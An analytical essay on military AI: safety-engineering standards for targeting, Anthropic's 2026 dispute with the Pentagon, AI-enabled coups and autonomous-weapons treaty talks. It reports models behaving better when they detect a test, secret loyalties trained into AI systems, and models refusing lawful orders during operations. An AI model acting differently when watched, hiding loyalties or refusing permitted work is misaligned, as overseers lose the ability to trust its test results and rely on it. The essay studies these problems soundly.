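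Schwarz replies that the threat from China is exaggerated, and points out that China spends much less on its armed forces than the United States does. That comparison is weak evidence, because American forces are spread around the world and Chinese soldiers and factories cost less. She is more persuasive about the form military AI has taken. Rivalry with China explains why the Pentagon wants AI, but investors' needs do more to explain who supplies it and on what terms. Fear of China might have led the Pentagon to build more software itself, or to insist on owning what it paid for. Instead, technology executives are pressing it to give up intellectual property rights, which could leave the military unable to change suppliers.

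To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare similar products from companies with and without venture funding, and see which won contracts and how well they had done in tests. Schwarz does not attempt this. She accepts that the armed forces may need reform and that some of the companies' promises may come true. *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) quotes the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in 1933 that modern war inextricably mixes military and economic matters. This fairly describes Ukraine, where start-ups supply an army that badly needs drones and also use the war to test and advertise their products.

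### How safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, and Sarah Myers West are more concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable than with who profits. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, and helped found the formal study of technological risk.

Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. In the modern version of this distinction, individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a technology in a given year, and societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. In a country of 10 million people, one technology might kill 1,000 people every year in separate accidents, while another usually kills nobody but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both kill 1,000 people a year on average, so each person has the same 1 in 10,000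 annual chance of dying from one as from the other, but the second has a much greater societal risk. Much of the disagreement between critical scholars and safety researchers reflects this difference. Critical scholars usually write about deaths that are already happening, one house or one truck at a time, while safety researchers fear the rare event that kills millions.

Starr thought that armies and autocracies give too much weight to societal risk, because they care most about the survival of the state, and that democracies use a mixture of both. In a democracy, he thought, engineers should measure the risk and leave the public's representatives to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of 1 per 100 million. (Khlaaf and West quote the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 1 in 100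 million is 0.01 per million.)

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular safeguards. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which state how often a safeguard may fail when needed. No army is known to apply these levels to targeting, but if one did, the officer who approves targets would be a safeguard that fails whenever the officer approves a wrong one.

| Level | Permitted failure rate | Wrong targets let through out of 100,000 |
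|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 to 10 |

An officer who only checks that the target is a man would fall far short of level 1, because nearly all the wrong targets would pass that check.

Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety organisations have set their own limits for AI because no public body has set one. They consider this undemocratic, and in the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, Khlaaf complains that people with "little public accountability" now make life-or-death decisions. The changes to usage policies in 2024 support the complaint, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each decided for themselves what an army could do with their models and could have changed their rules again a month later.

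Militaries, not AI companies, still decide how many people may die. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly set the limits on civilian deaths per strike. American commanders have similar authority, within the law, whatever software they use. The public had little say in such limits long before foundation models arrived.

The nuclear precedent is also less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. American regulators adopted formal safety goals for nuclear power stations in 1986, nearly thirty years after the first commercial station opened. Voters who accept the risk from a power station may live near it, but the people most at risk from an American targeting system usually cannot vote in American elections. Khlaaf and West recognise part of this problem when they ask "to whom safety is afforded". Congress could still vote for a limit that protects American soldiers but leaves farm workers in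 a truck abroad with very little protection.

### What the word "safety" came to mean

Khlaaf and West's most distinctive charge is that AI companies and safety organisations engage in "safety revisionism", borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning.

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI companies' use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm to people and surroundings in a particular use | Making a model follow intended goals, or checking it for dangerous abilities |
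| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use | An argument that may help to set the limit, or that a model will not undermine its developer's safeguards |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it | Trying to make a model produce harmful answers |

The difference matters most when somebody buys the system. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. For software that recognises trucks, the equivalent would be a test on the right kind of road, in the expected weather, with people trying to disguise the trucks. A high score on general puzzles can't replace that test, and neither can evidence that the model refuses to explain how to make a bomb. Khlaaf and West fear that an officer who hears that a company has a "safety case" will assume that the system meets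 the military standard. They give no example of this happening, but they show that AI companies and engineers use the term differently. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, used a safety case to set a target, whereas an engineer would expect the target to come first.

The Pentagon's conduct further supports them. Task Force Lima, which it set up in 2023 to study generative AI, looked mainly at what the models could do. When the task force ended, the Pentagon created a "rapid capabilities cell" to experiment with the models quickly. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced xAI's award six days after the company's chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. An award for prototypes does not put a model in charge of anything, but an engineer would want to know what caused the chatbot's failure before going further.

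It is less clear that safety researchers caused any of this. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". They argue that talk of alignment and hypothetical dangers had made people stop associating the word "safety" with power stations and aircraft, so safety was easier to dismiss. This may have helped Vance's rhetoric, but an administration that disliked regulation would probably have found another way to object to it.

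### Attention to weapons of mass destruction

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the debate about dangerous uses of foundation models concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hid the models' use for surveillance and targeting. Meredith Whittaker had taken part in the protest against Project Maven.

Their main example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Hardly any model was that large in 2024. Software that picks people out of surveillance data can be much smaller, so an army could use it without coming near the limit. Some governments and safety researchers also wanted to stop companies from publishing a model's internal numbers, or weights. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that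 attackers can extract training data, and even copy a model's behaviour, just by asking it questions.

Khlaaf and colleagues' central concern is personal data. Companies train foundation models on enormous amounts of text and images, including information about private people. In a war, an enemy could use this information to decide whom to watch or kill. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a Microsoft presentation that proposed training military systems on pictures from OpenAI's image generator, and a company that advertised automatic targeting reports based on public sources. They recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models, requiring armies to trace the data and labour behind any AI they use, and considering separate models for military work.

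The gap they describe was real, and it is clearest in companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, covered the risk that a stranger could use a model to help make a biological weapon, but not what a paying army might do with the model. It is harder to establish that one concern hid the other. Governments often leave military uses out of AI rules deliberately, as the European Union did. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued separate rules for AI in national security, which required a person to take part in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Officials were considering military AI, but in a setting where outsiders had less influence.

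Biological weapons also deserve attention because a model that helps someone release a deadly virus could kill far more people than a faulty targeting system. An office that has to choose between these dangers may reasonably start with biological weapons, but the companies selling to the Pentagon had enough staff to examine both.

### Whether safety researchers promoted the race

The 2025 paper's gravest accusation is that "AI safety" organisations and the companies used fears of China and of extinction to speed up military AI. To support the arms-race charge, Khlaaf and West repeatedly cite the same few texts. These include an article on keeping America's AI advantage, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a former White House official, and an interview with Amodei about democracies staying ahead. They also cite a piece by two CNAS analysts, Palantir's announcement of its partnership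 with Anthropic, and an article by Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Of these people, only Hendrycks spoke for a safety organisation outside the companies.

The evidence against Amodei is good. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company argued for an American lead while selling Claude to defence agencies. But Khlaaf and West's own references count against applying the same charge to the wider field. They cite a 2018 paper, co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then head of CSER in Cambridge, that warned against talk of an AI race. They also cite a 2022 article in which Haydn Belfield, of the same centre, and Christian Ruhl, who advised donors on the risks of autonomous weapons, told policymakers to distrust claims of new arms races. FLI had warned against an arms race since 2015 and in 2023 asked the companies to pause.

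The AI Now Institute wrote in an earlier post that the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on military AI. That was true of much alignment research, but Stuart Russell and FLI had by then campaigned against autonomous weapons for about a decade. It would be fairer to complain that they said much less about ordinary software for choosing targets.

In March 2025 Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argued that if one country tried to gain control over the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would deter every country from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. They opposed this kind of race, but they also advised countries to strengthen their armed forces with AI,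 and Scale AI won the Thunderforge contract that same month. Critical scholars could cite this as a clear example of fear of catastrophe and military business appearing together.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, disputed the strategy's assumption that national security agencies would inevitably take charge of advanced AI, a shift he calls "securitisation". In early 2025 he saw little sign of it. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it was not hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. Venture capitalists were already funding progress, and the technology investors close to President Trump wanted the government to stay out.

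Leicht thought that people were bringing securitisation about by predicting it. Predicting it could help defence companies win contracts, and might help safety advocates persuade Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product to regulate a strategic one. Once enough people predicted it, others would adapt their proposals to fit, and nobody would ask whether securitisation was a good idea. He warned that it would make decisions secret, make an arms race more likely and be very hard to reverse.

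Leicht's argument is close to what critical scholars say about sociotechnical imaginaries, but he reached it from concerns that many safety researchers share. He expected the "safety ecosystem" to help resist securitisation, alongside free-market conservatives and opponents of foreign wars. His doubts about the military value of general-purpose AI now look weaker. Four months later the Pentagon announced the four $200 million awards, and in 2026 it arranged to use Google's models for classified work. These deals do not refute his argument, because a self-fulfilling prophecy would also lead to them.

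Khlaaf and West use the security argument themselves. They warn that unreliable AI could put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and they want tests that help weapons destroy their intended targets lawfully. They may have chosen reasons that Pentagon officials would listen to, as Leicht suspects some safety advocates of doing. But their position differs from that of Lucy Suchman, who doubts that the targets themselves are well chosen.

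### Testing a system that learned from data

Safety researchers also reply that the older methods may not work on today's AI. An engineer can trace how each part of a conventional control system might fail and what would follow. A foundation model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify the ones that make it recognise a truck. Nobody can list everything the model might be asked to do either. Khlaaf and colleagues agree with much of this, since they say that nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind a commercial model.

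Testing from the outside is possible but demanding. If a safeguard passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Level 4 requires, at a minimum, that an officer and a model together let through fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong targets. To show this, an army would have to test them on about 30,000 targets it knew were wrong, and they would have to reject every one. The tests would also have to resemble the next war, in which the enemy will be trying to deceive the model.

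Another problem is that some models behave better when they detect a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alignment research is useful here because it covers this kind of failure, which traditional fault analysis does not. Khlaaf and West dismiss claims about a model's intentions as speculative, but a test result can mislead a buyer whether or not the model intends anything. They also write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That is too strong a claim about current models, but it remains a reasonable concern on a battlefield.

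The two approaches can be combined. Researchers at the University of York have been adapting safety cases to AI, and in 2022 Khlaaf and several people from OpenAI published a method for analysing the hazards of code-writing models. She and West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of what a model can do. They object to substituting those tests for evidence about a particular use.

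If the older methods cannot show that a model is safe enough for targeting, that is a reason not to use it for targeting until another method can. The AI Now Institute reaches this conclusion and says the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI. A moratorium would also rule out software for translating manuals or ordering spare parts, where mistakes are seldom fatal and an army could learn a lot from a trial. The argument is much stronger for systems that help choose whom to kill. In 2025 the Pentagon had no public limit on how often such a system could be wrong. Some of the clearest limits on what its new suppliers' models could do were in the companies' own usage policies, and two of Anthropic's limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

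## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic let the American armed forces use its model Claude for most of what they wanted, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal business.

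### The ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations, drawing on both sides' emails. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, cleared it for Top Secret work, and recorded no concern about it as a supplier until March 2026. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

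In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

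American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January, reportedly using Claude through Palantir's software. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied meaning to criticise any operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national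 security and using the Act implies that it is essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the armed forces six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

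OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that day. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says the company accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI replied to its critics by publishing part of the contract, which barred the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That is weaker than Anthropic's limit, because a defence secretary can change Pentagon policy without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch believes that Hegseth's January memo had already dropped the policy's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026) still treated that requirement as official policy in March.

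### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used a 2010 law and a 2018 law to exclude Anthropic. His formal letter was much narrower than his post. It covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

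Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, where the federal appeals court hears challenges under the 2018 law.

| What the government did | Court | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump told all agencies to stop using Claude | California | Blocked |
| Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic | California | Blocked |
| Hegseth excluded Anthropic under the 2010 law | California | Struck down on 27 August |
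| Hegseth excluded Anthropic under the 2018 law | Washington | Upheld on 25 September, rehearing requested |

Michael had explained the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after delivering it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were discussing new projects with Anthropic by April.

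In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active war. In September they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail.

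The failure Katsas described is possible, but a contract clause cannot cause it. A model might refuse an instruction because of its training, as the commercial version of Claude did with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the Pentagon used a different version, and any company's model might refuse an order unexpectedly. At a hearing in May, Katsas said that the Pentagon still had a concern even without a kill switch: "The model is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a much weaker reason for treating an American company as a potential saboteur than for not buying its model, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

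The Pentagon's better argument is about who controls the military's use of the technology. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception to a limit. No general would want to ask for permission during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objected to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

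Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

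### Principle and reliability

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Amodei did not think a promise to obey the law would prevent it. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so this objection would grow stronger as models improved.

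Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought they were premature. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were not reliable enough and the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted. That offer is incompatible with the view that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

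The division is not exact, because Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. But the difference matters because if a model makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Amodei's main public argument against autonomous weapons becomes an argument for using them, as it was for Ronald Arkin in 2009. Amodei did not say what error rate would be low enough, so nobody outside the company can tell when its objection would end.

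The first of the two limits also protected only Americans, and Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. If American forces had used a system like Lavender abroad, with an officer approving each strike, neither limit would have prohibited it. Peter Asaro of ICRAC raised this problem before the ultimatum, telling Scientific American that Lavender and the Gospel had essentially automated targeting, even though they fell outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. He accepted that people who decide which targets to bomb provide the kind of supervision campaigners want. But he thought they could still come to depend on the AI's choices, and that their approval did not show how carefully they had checked whether a target was lawful.

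### Praise, alarm and "safety theater"

Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, supported Anthropic on the day the deadline expired. The institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praised Anthropic and OpenAI for standing by both limits. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal the same day, which undercut his praise for the company. But Tegmark had also warned that people's safety and rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy", and had asked lawmakers to turn the limits into law. He went further than Amodei on autonomous weapons. He wanted them banned even if they worked well, because they could escalate a war by accident and spread cheaply to terrorists and hostile states.

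Human Rights Watch focused more on the Pentagon than on Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's refusal a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The refusal alone does not prove this, because a government could want controls on autonomous weapons and still object to a company setting them. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for domestic surveillance and would keep unmanned weapons under human oversight. But those assurances were much less credible if Hegseth had dropped the requirement for human judgement a month earlier.

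Khlaaf, of AI Now, called Anthropic's position "safety theater" that distracted people from how badly generative AI performs. She also considered the difference between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because the person who approves a strike is prone to automation bias. She argued that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support.

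Whether this follows depends on how many mistakes the human reviewer catches. Suppose a share *e* of the targets a model proposes are wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of those. An autonomous weapon would attack all the wrong targets, but with the reviewer, the share of proposals that lead to a wrongful attack falls to *e* × (1 − *c*). If an army will tolerate wrongful attacks from a share *t* of proposals, the reviewer must catch at least 1 − *t*/*e* of the mistakes. The table sets *t* at 1% as an illustration.

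| Wrong targets among the model's proposals | Share of mistakes the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |

A model can therefore be too unreliable to attack on its own but good enough to advise a careful person. Khlaaf's inference holds when *c* is close to zero, as it probably was for officers who spent 20 seconds checking that the target Lavender had marked was a man. It also holds when a model is so bad that no realistic reviewer could make up for it. Between those extremes, somebody has to measure how well reviewers catch errors. In his statement, Amodei defended Claude's use in planning operations without saying how often the planners notice its errors.

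The inference also assumes that the two jobs are equally hard. A drone may have to interpret a moving scene in seconds, using a small onboard computer with no connection to its base, whereas an analyst's software can spend an hour comparing documents. In other cases decision support is harder. Recognising warships at sea, as a missile might, takes much less judgement than deciding which men in a city belong to an armed group. A company that applied Khlaaf's reasoning carefully would set limits by the difficulty of the task and the quality of the checks, and would rule out some forms of decision support before some autonomous weapons.

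Khlaaf also wrote that generative AI often achieves only "50% accuracy", but she gave no source for the figure and did not say what task it describes. Accuracy of 50% would be no better than a coin toss for deciding whether a vehicle is a tank, but impressive for naming an obscure official from memory. Neither result could be used to judge how well a model translates an intercepted phone call.

Published "hallucination rates" are easy to misread in the same way. Some measure how often a model guessed instead of admitting ignorance, as a share of the questions it could not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second 5%. The first would also give 24 wrong answers, so about 71% of its answers would be right. The second would give two wrong answers, so about 97% would be right.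 Neither figure shows how often a model would choose the wrong truck.

Khlaaf's broader worry does not depend on the 50% figure. In a campaign with 13,000 targets, like the one against Iran, even a 1% error rate would mean attacks on 130 wrong targets. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to publish error rates for the systems it uses, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's limits.

### An army that needs nobody's consent

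Amodei had another argument against autonomous weapons, which would apply even if they worked perfectly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagined millions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI. Whoever commanded them could defeat other armies or suppress dissent at home with hardly anyone else's cooperation. Lin's ruling quotes Amodei's call for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He still thought democracies might need these weapons for defence, but wanted strong safeguards against their misuse.

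The argument starts from the fact that a ruler who wants to seize power illegally has always needed people to pass on the orders, drive the tanks and be willing to shoot. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If a plot requires 20 unit commanders, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 units are machines running the same software, the plotters may need to control only that software.

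Soldiers do not decide independently whether to obey, since they watch what others do. Their refusal can also fail to prevent violence. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other units carried out the massacre. The need for soldiers' consent is therefore an unreliable protection, though it has sometimes been the only one left.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought developed this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the takeover or break into military systems. They proposed remedies including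 building AI that refuses to help with a coup, checking models for hidden loyalties, and preventing any one person from controlling too many military systems.

The first remedy conflicts with what the Pentagon wanted. A drone that refuses illegal orders is useful if the president is staging a coup, but Katsas worried about models that stop working when commanders need them. Someone must decide in advance which orders the machine should refuse, and must expect that it will sometimes refuse a lawful one. Anthropic's limits did not solve this problem because they were contract clauses, which a government willing to overthrow the constitution would be unlikely to respect.

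By the same argument, keeping one human in the loop is not enough. Under Anthropic's definition, a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves its targets, but one loyal officer could approve thousands of them. The number of people who can independently refuse matters more. Decision-support software is already reducing that number, since Maven let about 20 soldiers do the work of more than 2,000. Anyone who accepts Amodei's argument about coups therefore has a reason to worry about decision-support software, which his second limit allowed.

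Amodei feared an army that turns against its own citizens because no soldier can refuse. Critics of militarism start with other victims, such as the families in Gaza whose houses were bombed. Soldiers' ability to refuse did not protect those families, because soldiers and officers cooperated in the bombing. It also would not protect the victims of an unjust war that an elected government ordered and its soldiers willingly fought. Anthropic did not oppose the use of its model in particular wars. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States", whereas critical scholars often think such language helps drive an arms race.

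AI Now also writes about the concentration of power, but it means the power of large technology companies. Hegseth made a similar complaint when he said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West had already objected that AI companies set limits on risk with little public accountability. This is a problem for anyone who praises Anthropic, because a good limit does not make a company's refusal any more democratic. But Hegseth's solution was to give the decision to his own department, and no other body had told the department to keep a human in control of its weapons.

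The two groups are closer on surveillance. Michael Klare, who studies peace and world security, sympathised with Amodei's fear because the government was already using related tools at home. He described how the immigration agency ICE uses Palantir software to combine passport, tax and social security records on people it may deport, and uses face recognition to identify protesters. He found no sign that the Pentagon had joined this work.

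### Employees across the companies

While Anthropic was considering the ultimatum, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. They were right to worry about division, because the Pentagon had several suppliers of advanced models by 2026, and a refusal could block those uses only if every supplier joined it. In 2018, Google's employees had got their company to leave Project Maven, but Palantir took over the work. OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon within days of the letter, and in April Google agreed to supply its models for classified work.

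The letter resembled FLI's 2018 pledge more than the academics' letter against Maven. A signatory could still help an army choose targets, as long as a person approved them. That probably made it easier to gather signatures inside companies that already had military customers. It also meant the campaign could do little about the systems critical scholars considered most urgent.

Thirty-eight people who worked on AI at major companies then filed a court brief in California, warning that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology's dangers. OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in the Washington appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists other briefs on the same side from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, former military leaders and 149 former judges.

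This unusually broad alliance was not a coalition against autonomous weapons, since a retired general could want such weapons and still think the government should not punish a company for arguing about them. Neither FLI nor AI Now filed a brief of its own in the appeal. Some opponents of military AI took their case to the public instead. On 6 March, activists went to the National Mall in Washington and put up signs showing robot dogs to protest against OpenAI's contract.

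### Bills in Congress

Tegmark had demanded a law, and in March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who had worked at the CIA and the Pentagon, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill people without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two provisions match Anthropic's limits, but a law would bind every supplier and would not depend on a company's willingness to lose a contract. It would also answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. However, an officer could still authorise a strike after a 20-second check unless Congress also defined what counts as authorisation.

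The nuclear provision goes beyond anything Anthropic had demanded. Klare reports that Michael asked Amodei during the negotiations whether the company would object if the Pentagon used Claude to help shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, and that Amodei reportedly said it would not. Shooting down a missile is very different from launching one, and few people would want a company to forbid it. Still, the exchange shows that the two sides discussed nuclear operations.

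Congress had considered the launch question before. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and the Republican Representative Ken Buck proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but in December 2024 Congress included in its annual defence act a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should require positive human action.

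Klare is more worried about AI's role before a president decides whether to launch. The United States plans to spend $154 billion over ten years modernising its nuclear command and communications, and he expects AI to help interpret an attack and draw up possible responses. If the software exaggerated the attack or left out the milder options, a president with full legal control could still order a disastrous launch. A ban on launches by AI would not prevent that.

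## Treaty negotiations up to November 2026

An American law would bind only American forces, so campaigners who want rules for other armies too have looked mainly to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and most wanted to. After five days and most of a night, they agreed to work on a text until 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding.

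### What most advocates want a treaty to do

The campaign began in 2013 by demanding a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Most advocates now propose a treaty that would prohibit weapons that target people, along with weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand and predict, and would regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war and is unrelated to the roboticists' ICRAC, wants to prohibit weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and those that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for much the same prohibitions.

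A weapon can be unpredictable because nobody understands its software, or because nobody knows what it will encounter after launch. A ban on weapons that people cannot explain would, if read strictly, prohibit any weapon that relies on a large neural network. The word "sufficiently" avoids that result, but somebody then has to decide how much understanding is enough. Safety researchers would want the ban to cover a system that behaves well in tests and differently in battle. The escalation they fear would be harder to cover because it can arise between two weapons that are each predictable alone.

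People who worry about distinction, human dignity or cheap mass killing can all support the proposed ban on targeting humans, which would cover all the drones in *Slaughterbots*. The proposal is popular partly because governments can agree on the rule without agreeing on the reason for it.

A weapon can kill people without targeting them. If an army programs a drone to attack trucks, it can say that the drone targets vehicles, even if the army only wants to kill the men inside. Türk tried to address this by including weapons that target people "in practice" as well as by design. But a tank is a lawful target even with a crew inside, and few governments would accept a rule that protected tanks. The safety of farm workers in a truck would therefore depend mostly on how the treaty regulated weapons that attack objects.

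The ICRC proposes limiting the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, and the duration, area and scale of their use. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time, and some weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

A simple calculation shows why limits on time and area matter. Suppose that *v* civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes a share *e* of them for its target. A weapon that searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours will make, on average,

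*v* × *A* × *T* × *e*

mistakes. The table assumes five vehicles an hour per square kilometre and an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Area searched | Time | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| 1 km² | 24 hours | 120 | 0.12 |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 250 | 0.25 |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | 12,000 | 12 |

The same software is nearly harmless in one case and attacks a dozen civilian vehicles in another. Among the ICRC's other limits, keeping the weapon away from civilians brings *v* close to zero, and restricting it to targets that are hard to confuse with civilian objects, such as warships, lowers *e*. A limit on scale caps the total number of mistaken attacks, because a drone with one missile can attack only once.

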